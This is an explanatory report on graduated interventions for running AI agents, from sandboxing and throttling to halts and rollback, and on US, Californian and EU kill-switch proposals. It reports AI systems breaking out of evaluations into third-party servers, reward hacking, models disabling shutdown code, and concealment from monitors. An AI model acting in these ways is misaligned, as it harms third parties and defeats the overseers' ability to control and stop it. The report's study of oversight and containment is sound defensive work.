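# Graduated interventions on running AI systems: sandboxing, restriction, pausing, halting and rollback

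## The kinds of intervention and how they differ

An intervention on a running AI system is a step someone takes, after the system has started work, to change what it can do or repair what it has done. Those responsible for the system can isolate it, narrow its permissions, slow it down, pause it, switch it off, or put things back as they were. The choice matters most for agents. An agent is an AI model joined to software (the harness) that lets it act through tools over many steps. Its mistakes therefore include side effects as well as bad text. Side effects are changes outside the agent itself, such as a sent e-mail, a payment or a deleted file.

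An online shop's agent, for example, reads complaints, decides which customers should get refunds, and sends the money through a payment provider. One morning it begins refunding orders that nobody returned. Sandboxing would put the agent in an environment that limits which files, processes, credentials and network addresses it can reach, so that its refunds go to a dummy payment service that moves no real money. Restriction would narrow its permissions, say to refunds under $20. Throttling would limit it to five refunds an hour, each as likely to be wrong as before. A pause would freeze the run partway through the queue, with its state saved, until someone had looked at the problem and let the work resume. A halt would end the run, and restarting it would require a new decision. Suspension would withdraw access to the model behind the agent, for this shop or for all the developer's customers,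 but the developer would keep the model. A state rollback would return the shop's order records to their condition before the errors, while a version rollback would replace the model or the program with an earlier version that handled refunds properly. Neither kind of rollback would recover money from customers' bank accounts. For that, the shop would need a compensating action, which is a new step that offsets one it cannot erase, such as charging the customer's card.

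### What an intervention can act on

A language model by itself never pays anyone. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, builds on this point: the model emits a request, and a program that holds the relevant account carries it out. That program is ordinary software. Someone can revoke its credential, close its account or cut its connection, whatever text the model produces. (This works only while the agent cannot reach the controls themselves, a condition Perez insists on and which recent agents have not always met.)

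The smallest target for an intervention is a single action. A user at an approval prompt can refuse one refund, or the operator, meaning the business that runs the agent, can write a rule that refuses it automatically. The time to refuse may be short, because it ends at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer withdraw the action on its own. An intervention can also target a run, which is the whole stretch of work from start to finish. The user and the operator can both pause or halt a run, and the cloud provider can shut down the server it runs on. If the refund agent has handed part of its queue to other agents, however, stopping the parent leaves them running. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* identifies this gap in one published set of shutdown recommendations.

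Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to an account or service. The operator or the payment provider that issued them can revoke them. Practitioners in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* favor this approach, though they work for security vendors and have an interest in it. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert would give each agent workload its own identity and revoke that identity's access if necessary. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends credentials that expire on a timer, so access ends even if nobody notices a fault. Operators and cloud providers can also block the payment service's network address, so the agent cannot reach it whatever keys it holds.

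The deployed model often belongs to another company. Its developer can refuse to serve one customer or everybody, and a government can order the developer to do so. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Interventions can also target a model's training, but in practice it is mostly the developer who can make them. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back a model's training in February, after finding reward hacking (high scores from exploiting flaws in the scoring), and had frozen some of its training environments in April. It had announced neither step at the time.

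Perez classifies interventions by location and lists six sites: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Several firms usually share control of these sites, and a halt at any one leaves something running. Stopping the model from answering leaves the program running, with its calls already issued. If the program's server is shut down, someone or something can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

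It is often unsettled who may act, even in a single deployment. When AI comes embedded in business software, for example, an IT Brew article raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should stop it. Perez provides some evidence about what is missing in practice. He had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. About 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained involved no stop. In 632 cases a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. Perez acknowledges that this share depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Where the harm was physical or the system was agentic, the missing element was usually the technical capacity to stop, so that is the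 more likely problem for a refund agent.

### Why the classes do not form one scale

The classes of intervention can't be reliably ranked from gentle to drastic, with throttling near one end and shutdown at the other, because a measure that looks mild can do more damage than a halt. Suppose an agent issues each refund by telling the payment provider to send the money and then marking the order as refunded in the shop's records. If an engineer revokes the agent's permission to edit records after the first step but before the second, the money is sent but the order still looks as if it needs a refund. Another run or a clerk may then pay it again. A halt that waits for the current refund to finish avoids this problem.

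In industrial plants, too, how operators stop a process can matter as much as the decision to stop it. Perez describes chemical works where an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process contains. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop, then cutting power.

The ranking also fails to account for how many users an intervention affects. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send each hour. Under the old cap, agent-like systems ran out of prompts several minutes into every hour and stopped. Under the new one, they flourish, and so does their misuse. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. For the agents,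 this throttle amounts to a halt every hour, and it also restricts blameless users, so it is a much larger intervention than halting one shop's refund agent.

The conventional ranking has some support at its most severe end. *Deployment Corrections* says shutdown is more likely than targeted limits to seriously harm downstream users. It could break their applications and, in certain industries, cause deaths. The harm grows as users come to depend on the system. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either.

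Rollback repairs side effects that have already happened, whereas the other classes prevent ones that have yet to happen, so it does not belong on the line with them. Halting an agent at any of Perez's six sites does not recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a changed record. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the software frameworks used to build agents, therefore leaves rollback guarantees out of its definition of what a stop must do. The controls catalogue that Stanford Law School describes also separates its kill switch from rollback and quarantine. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* puts the measures in sequence: staff first quarantine the faulty thread or transaction queue, and if they cannot correct the fault, they may be able to revert the database or files to a known safe state. The order matters because an agent that is still running will probably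 soon corrupt the shop's records again after an engineer restores them.

### Proportionality and reversibility

If no single scale ranks the measures, choosing among them requires another test. Courts in many countries review state measures for proportionality, and the three requirements they use also apply to interventions on AI systems. Suitability means the measure can achieve its aim. Necessity means no gentler measure would achieve it as well. Balance means the measure's drawbacks are smaller than the harm it prevents.

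Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40, and 20 of them are wrong, for a loss of $800 a day. Whether throttling is suitable depends on the aim, so someone has to state that first. Throttling won't prevent every wrong refund, but it may keep the loss tolerable while engineers look for the fault. Suspending the model for all the developer's customers would work, but it fails the necessity test because halting one shop's agent works just as well. Halting the agent may still fail the balance test, because it saves $800 a day by delaying 980 refunds that the shop owes. If the wrong refunds are mostly large ones, holding large refunds for a clerk's approval is probably better than throttling or halting.

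Lawmakers have rarely addressed the harm that stopping an AI system could cause. Of the forty governance instruments in Perez's survey, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop, and he found just two proposals that take account of this harm. One was California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

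Interventions also differ in reversibility, and those that nobody can reverse have greater downsides. Reversibility involves two separate questions: whether someone can lift the intervention, and whether someone can undo the system's side effects. Staff can lift a pause in a moment, but that doesn't recover refunds the system issued before it. A developer that decommissions a model and destroys its data, one of the options in *Deployment Corrections*, cannot bring the model back, even if its side effects are easy to repair. Perez describes a small real case of a harmful stop, in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and persuaded an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

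### Watching and intervening

Monitoring is finding out what a system is doing, and intervention is changing it. A dashboard that shows refunds tripling, for example, only monitors them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both as parts of control and gives off-switches and override protocols as examples of intervention. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllable AI systems, also treats them as separate functions, with intervention covering blocking, redirecting, pausing and terminating. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds a step between them, dividing the control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The extra step is useful because the person who sees an alarm may have a stop button but lack the authority to press it.

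In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a related distinction between control and oversight. They define control as operational, meaning that it happens before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or takes place at the level of management and policy, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them or give people incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight can prevent failures only if it can trigger a control. One of their examples is anomaly detection, where an alert helps only if the person who receives it can intervene. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected 94.7 percent of agents' violations, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. That warning is useful only if a person or an automatic rule can pause the agent in time.

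A shop clerk who approves each refund before it goes out exercises control, while one who reviews yesterday's refunds exercises oversight. The later review recovers money only as far as the shop can claim it back. Manheim and Homewood see this as the main limit on after-the-fact review once someone has detected the failure. Banks can sometimes accept this limit because they catch some frauds in time to reverse the transaction.

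The distinction also depends on where people draw the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector on an automated production line. Managers can describe her as overseeing the machinery from outside, or as one component of a larger system with a human in the loop. Her job is the same either way, but the description can affect how the company manages the system, so Manheim and Homewood want companies to document which one they are using.

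### A working list of classes

No standards body appears to have issued a shared list of control classes for developers, operators and regulators. The nearest candidate, ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is more a framework for building controllable systems than a catalogue of measures. It covers observing and changing a system's state, transferring control and the cost of doing so, and testing that control works.

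Other lists of interventions differ according to the perspective they are written from. *Deployment Corrections* is written from the perspective of a developer that serves a model to customers. It sorts twenty options into five classes (limits on users, on frequency of access, on capabilities and on use cases, plus shutdown) and treats them as tools to combine. It has no class for pausing an agent's run or for undoing side effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) starts from the agent's run and defines six ways to interrupt it. Its pause suspends the agent at its current point until a stated condition resolves or an optional time limit passes. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, names four measures.

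The seven classes from the refund example are therefore a working list. Each class is defined by what it restricts, how it is enforced and what it takes to lift it.

| Class | What it restricts | What enforces it | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | The files, processes, credentials and network addresses within the agent's reach | The computing environment and network around the agent | Moving the agent out, or opening a connection |
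| Restriction | Which actions the agent may take, and on what terms | Permission checks in the harness or in the tool's own service | A new grant of permission |
| Throttling | How fast or how much the system acts or computes | A quota in the harness, the tool or the developer's servers | A higher quota |
| Pause | Progress of a run, with its state kept | The harness | A decision to resume, or a condition set in advance |
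| Halt | Continuation of the run | The harness, or whoever controls the server | A new decision to start |
| Suspension | Access to a deployed model, for some or all users | The developer, sometimes under a government's order | A decision to restore access |
| Rollback | Nothing in advance; it restores an earlier state or version | Backups, saved states and stored versions | Reinstating the later state or version, if someone kept it |

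These kinds of intervention can overlap. For example, requiring a clerk to approve a refund restricts the agent's permissions and may also pause the run while the clerk decides.

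## Graduated powers in law: the US AI Kill Switch Act and its alternatives

A bill before the US Congress would supply the legal authority that Perez most often found missing, at least over the largest developers. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the House on July 23, 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or stop its AI system after a serious incident. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

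The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What developers would have to be able to do

The bill applies only to a company that operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers that technology to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The online shop with the faulty refund agent would therefore have no duties under the bill, though the developer of the model behind the agent might. These figures are only initial, because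 the Secretary would revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (the computation that produces a model's answers), end users' access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The suspensions would apply to accounts, users or patterns of use that the companies or the Secretary have identified as risky, unlawful or in breach of the terms of service. The bill defines neither "stop inference" nor "shut down", but a shutdown presumably extends to some of the software around the model.

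All four capabilities cut people off from the model, and they differ mainly in how many people lose access. None of them slows a model down or removes one ability, such as running code, while leaving the rest. Those gentler measures appear in a separate paragraph, which tells the Secretary only to *consider* requiring them. The paragraph describes a graduated framework with five kinds of measure:

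- throttling the rate of inference, users' access or the computing power allotted to the system
- disabling or restricting a capability
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The Secretary could consider this framework, reject it, and still comply with the bill. The sponsors describe a stronger requirement. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists the ability to throttle among the things the bill would require of developers in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu makes the same claim in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026).

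The difference could matter in an emergency. Suppose a model update gives the refund agents at thousands of shops the same fault. A developer that had met only the four mandatory requirements might be unable to throttle them, and the Secretary could then do little more than choose which shops to cut off. Throttling may be less of a problem than the other measures, because developers that sell access to a model commonly cap each customer's use already. A firm requirement would probably make more difference to disabling a single capability or keeping an earlier version ready to take over, because these need more preparation.

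The binding rule is also due before the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, after 90 days rather than 180. Companies might have to prove they can shut a system down before the government has published any guidance on doing so.

### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", of which the bill recognizes four kinds. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is behavior that the system's developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The third is the system concealing a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include altering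 safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking or attacking a system to find its flaws.

The Next Web calls the bar high, at least on paper. That's fair for the bill's thresholds on company size, deaths and damage, but the other three triggers don't require any harm. If the shop's agent had learned to refund everybody because that raised its satisfaction scores, it would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. If the agent ran on a covered model, a Secretary could perhaps call this a loss of control.

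The harm figures are also lower than those in California's existing law, Senate Bill 53. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the law counts a risk as catastrophic at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. But the law only requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and gives the state no power to stop a model.

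Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The company must then take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This may include any of the four mandatory capabilities, and the wording also allows a milder step such as throttling. But the action has to be proportionate only to the incident. The bill does not require the Secretary to choose the gentlest measure that would work or to weigh the harm to people who rely on the model, so it omits two of the three parts of a proportionality test. Lieu writes that the government would restrict first and shut down only when nothing less would work. The bill doesn't state that rule, though a court might read it into the word "proportionate".

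The graduated framework's measures apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, but the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation blurs this difference in the sponsors' press release, where he praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The difference may be fairly small in practice, since a model might hide something from its monitors long before it hurt anyone.

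The requirement for a covered incident weakens one of Lieu's best arguments. He points to the June 2026 export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and says officials had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. By his account, the government acted on a judgment about risk, having found the models' safeguards inadequate. The Kill Switch Act would not have given the Secretary even a mild option unless a covered incident had also taken place.

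A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), notify operators and users, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review, and must report to Congress. Preserving the weights lets the company restore the same model later, even after a full shutdown. However, the House bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the Secretary should lift one.

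The developer has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no response counts as a refusal. A model could therefore be offline for a week before its developer gets a decision. The developer also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill doesn't address whether the court may suspend the order during its review.

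Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's covered revenue in 25 days. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider good faith and voluntary disclosure. Minor violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery carry no penalty.

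### Whether the bill covers the July 2026 breach

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents left an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill's exclusion for structured testing could leave that breach uncovered, a concern Broadband Breakfast raises.

On one reading, the exclusion covers the whole episode. OpenAI said the incident occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation. This was structured testing in the ordinary sense, and the agents were still working on their assigned task. The bill's definitions give this reading some support, since they describe red-teaming as structured testing that meets several conditions, including a controlled environment. If the controlled environment is what distinguishes red-teaming, then "other structured testing" can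 include tests without one, and a test whose barriers failed might still qualify.

The opposite reading depends on where the harmful conduct took place. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test, and its systems were not a controlled environment. The break-in therefore occurred outside structured testing, even though the agents' task began inside it. This reading fits the exclusion's likely purpose of letting developers provoke dangerous behavior in the laboratory without triggering a federal order each time. Otherwise, a developer that attacked a stranger's servers could avoid an order by calling the attack an evaluation.

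The purpose seems to favor covering the breach, but the wording slightly favors excluding it. The drafters probably did not have this case in mind, since the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. A short amendment stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects a third party's property without consent would settle the matter.

The bill might not cover the breach for two other reasons. First, at least one of the models involved was unreleased, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The text is slightly broader, because it applies the third-party condition to the company and defines a covered system by computing cost alone. OpenAI could qualify through the products it sells, and its unreleased models could then be covered if they cost enough to develop. Second, the loss-of-control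 trigger may not apply, because it depends on unintended *goals*. Lieu describes the model as trying to finish its homework, which suggests that OpenAI had set the goal and only the means were unintended. The breach might still qualify under the listed example of altering safety restrictions without authorization.

The trigger for interfering with a shutdown raises the same problem about testing. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, describes experiments in which some models altered or disabled the part of a program that was meant to stop them. The bill would treat such conduct as a covered incident in a deployed system but not in an experiment.

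### Where the graduated measures came from

The bill's heading refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase goes back to the 2023 proposal *Deployment Corrections*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams. The bill's measures closely resemble the proposal's. The proposal's limits on frequency of access became throttling, and its limits on capabilities and its shutdown option appear almost unchanged. Its limits on users became the power to suspend accounts, which the bill makes mandatory. The bill also includes moving to a backup or an earlier version, which is not one of the proposal's five classes.

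The bigger change is that the Secretary decides instead of the developer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote for developers, who know their own systems. A Secretary working from incident reports has less information and more power, and may find it harder to tell which small correction would be enough. This is a reason to build and test the gentler measures in advance, but the bill leaves that optional.

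The bill grades its response by how severe and how immediate the risk is. Ross Gruetzemacher's 2026 proposal also grades by severity, in classes from 0 to 2, but he would also distinguish by cause, using circuit breakers for accidents and escalation for adversarial systems. In general, a circuit breaker is an automatic rule that interrupts a process when a measurement passes a limit, as when a stock exchange suspends trading after a steep fall in prices.

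The cause of an incident affects whether a mild measure will hold. A refund agent with a software bug will not look for a way around a cap of five refunds an hour, so an automatic cap could be enough. If a system is working against its operators, someone has to check that each restriction works and have a harsher one ready. The bill's triggers cover both kinds of case, including accidental damage over $100 million and concealment from a monitor, which looks more adversarial. Both lead to the same power and the same loose standard of proportionality. The drawback of grading by cause is that investigators may not know the cause in the first hours. Severity is often easier to estimate, at least when the harm is visible.

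### Other laws and proposals

The European Union's AI Act is already law, but its Article 14 does not yet apply because lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The US bill would require a company to be able to stop a model, but would set no requirement for the condition of the model's unfinished work afterwards. The refund agent, for example, could be stopped after sending money but before recording the payment, though Article 14 probably wouldn't cover an ordinary refund agent either, since it would fall outside the EU's high-risk categories.

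Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell for many uses. Where necessary and appropriate, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can make these requests before any incident occurs. Its AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can then make the provider's commitments binding. This procedure is slower and more negotiated than a US emergency order, and it suits a model with weak safeguards better than an attack in progress. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

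Early intervention also depends on the authorities hearing about problems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that regulators should interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose, or similar incidents will go unreported. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The US bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, which is a long time if the aim is an emergency stop.

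In the US Senate, the Republican John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any company selling an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill on September 16, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected. A House bill of the same name followed on September 24, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

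Other members of Congress have proposed different approaches. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. It aims to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents on their own networks, through standards and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). For the shop with the refund agent, this is arguably more useful than a federal order to the model's developer. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley has a separate safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the three Senate proposals to advance.

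California has gone furthest in describing what a graduated emergency order might look like, but it has not enacted one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, then revisited the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026. The order asked state agencies for recommendations by November 16. It did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The resulting proposal, which Newsom released in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

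UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency, says that before acting, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measures sufficient to remove the threat, and rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, and that the panel wants critical incidents reported within 48 hours.

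These conditions fill several gaps in the federal bill by allowing action before harm, including a necessity test and providing for the order to be lifted. They're also easier to write in a report than in a statute that has to survive lobbying and litigation. The recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts, and its members could not propose new bills before December 7. Congress may also limit what the state can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. In the United Kingdom, lawmakers have rejected an amendment on the subject.

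| Measure | Who would decide | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer judges it necessary | Blocked on the Senate's fast track; House bill introduced |
| California's recommendations | State officials | On compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Awaiting legislation |
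| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | While the system is in use | Enacted, not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | In force |

### Objections and replies

Many businesses now build their daily work around a few models, and an order against one of them could stop that work without warning. Gary Barlet of Illumio, which sells security products, told ITPro that a kill switch could itself cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security vendor, expects smaller firms to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

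Rand Paul raised a version of this objection to Kennedy's bill, saying that doctors might have to build kill switches into software that analyzes prescriptions. Lieu's bill largely avoids this problem through its revenue and computing thresholds. A hospital wouldn't have to build a kill switch, but it could still lose its prescription software overnight if the underlying model went offline.

Lieu replies that society already fits emergency stops to factories, subways and power grids, and that regulators routinely recall dangerous food, toys and cars. The comparison with recalls is weaker than it looks, because an owner can usually keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired, whereas a hosted model stops for everyone at once. A better reply is that the bill's optional measures include moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. When writing the rule on capabilities,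 the Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders, where it would matter more.

Customers can reduce the damage by listing which processes depend on which model and arranging alternatives, as Guccione and Barlet recommend. Few seem ready even to stop their own agents. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

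**Abuse of power.** Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". The bill requires a formal determination, consultation with two other officials and a report to Congress, and court review is possible. But the same Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the remedy, rule on the first appeal and set the fine, and the officials consulted would have no veto. Because the trigger can be as loose as an unintended goal, a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a reason easily.

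A weakness of Kennedy's proposal to leave the switch with developers is that the final safeguard would rest with companies racing each other to build more powerful models, as Világgazdaság points out. A company that stops its best product loses customers to rivals that don't. California's idea of a state order only when the company refuses to act is a reasonable compromise, though it delays action while officials establish that the company has refused.

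Lieu's strongest reply is that the US government has already taken a model offline, using a trade rule not designed for the purpose. If officials will act in an emergency anyway, a procedure with defined triggers and an appeal is better than an improvised one. The argument would be more convincing if the bill restricted the use of export controls for this purpose, but it leaves those powers unchanged. Lieu also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters support having the switch, but it provides little evidence about whether they want a cabinet secretary to control it.

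**Open weights.** Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can shut down its own service but not the copies other people run. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-center networks, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

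The bill deals with released weights only indirectly. A developer that released weights and offered no hosted service would probably not be a covered company. One that did both could be covered, and would then have to give the Secretary a shutdown capability that it could not fully deliver. When revising the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers make weights available, so a later rule could exempt such models or cover more of them. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu answers that advanced models with closed weights are the ones already hacking other companies. This is a good reason to begin with closed models, but it doesn't help with a stolen copy or with a model that has obtained its own weights. The bill lists the latter as a loss of control, and in that case an order to the developer may come too late.

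Once a copy of a model is running outside its developer's reach, the remaining option is to control the hardware. The data center's operator can disconnect the processors, the network or the power, whatever the developer or the model does. The House bill makes little use of this option. It mentions computing power among the things a company might throttle, but it applies only to covered companies, and a firm that only rented servers to someone running a downloaded model would probably not be one.

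If a law did reach data centers, cutting the power to stop one model could also take a hospital's records offline, because customers share these buildings. Officials would also need to know which data center held the copy, and a model small enough to run on a laptop might not be in a data center at all.

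## Sandboxing: how isolation is built, and the evaluations that were left connected

A sandbox isolates a single agent rather than a whole data center. The agent keeps working, but its mistakes can affect less. This protection depends on several layers of fairly ordinary software, and on somebody checking that the layers work as assumed. In several tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026, nobody had checked the layers well enough, and the models broke into real companies.

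### How the layers work

Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to fix the program that causes its faulty refunds. The agent has to edit code, install packages (ready-made pieces of software) and run tests, so it needs a real computer. That computer, the host, may also hold customer records that the agent has no reason to access.

The simplest barrier is a separate user account, which operating systems have offered for decades. The operator runs the agent under its own account, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, stops that account from opening other accounts' private files or interfering with their processes. This barely slows the agent. But the agent still shares the kernel and the network connection with everything else on the machine, and it can read any file that all accounts are allowed to read.

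Programs do most things through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do something such as open a file or start another program. A system-call filter makes the kernel reject some of these requests. The filter slows programs very little and shields parts of the kernel that the agent never needs, but the agent still shares the rest with the host. The usual Linux filter is also crude, since it can block a program from opening files but can't distinguish one file from another. If it blocks too much, programs crash, which is a nuisance with a coding agent because nobody knows in advance what it will run.

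A container gives the agent its own files, process list and network settings, and can cap the agent's memory and processor time. Containers start quickly and run at close to full speed. All the containers on a host use the same kernel, though, so a flaw in the kernel could expose the host and every other container. If an engineer connects a host folder to the container for convenience, the agent can access that folder too.

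Google's gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. Pure computation runs about as fast as before, but file and network operations take longer, so installing packages, which involves many of them, is slower. Some software won't run because gVisor doesn't reproduce every Linux feature.

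A small virtual machine, such as the kind Amazon's Firecracker creates, gives the agent its own kernel. The agent shares only the physical hardware and the software that divides it up. These machines can start in a fraction of a second, but each one needs memory for its kernel, and moving files in and out is more awkward. If that isn't enough isolation, the shop can give the agent a separate computer.

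None of these layers determines whether the agent can reach the internet. A virtual machine with an open connection protects the host but no one else. An outbound allowlist addresses this by blocking connections to all unlisted addresses. It has little effect on speed, but it makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't read documentation on an unlisted site until someone adds it. The list also has to apply to every route out of the sandbox, including any the engineers have forgotten, a requirement known as complete mediation.

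A shared permitted address can also connect sandboxes that look separate. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), describes separately sandboxed training runs that shared a package cache. He warns that people's personal agents, connected in the same way by e-mail or Slack, would have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine.

The last layer keeps passwords and keys out of the sandbox. A proxy, a program that relays requests, runs outside the sandbox and adds the key to each request, so the agent can use the service without being able to copy the key. Keys that expire quickly limit the damage if one leaks. However, every request then depends on the proxy, and a long job can fail when a key expires. The agent can also still do everything the key allows, such as issue a wrong refund, unless the shop limits its permissions as well.

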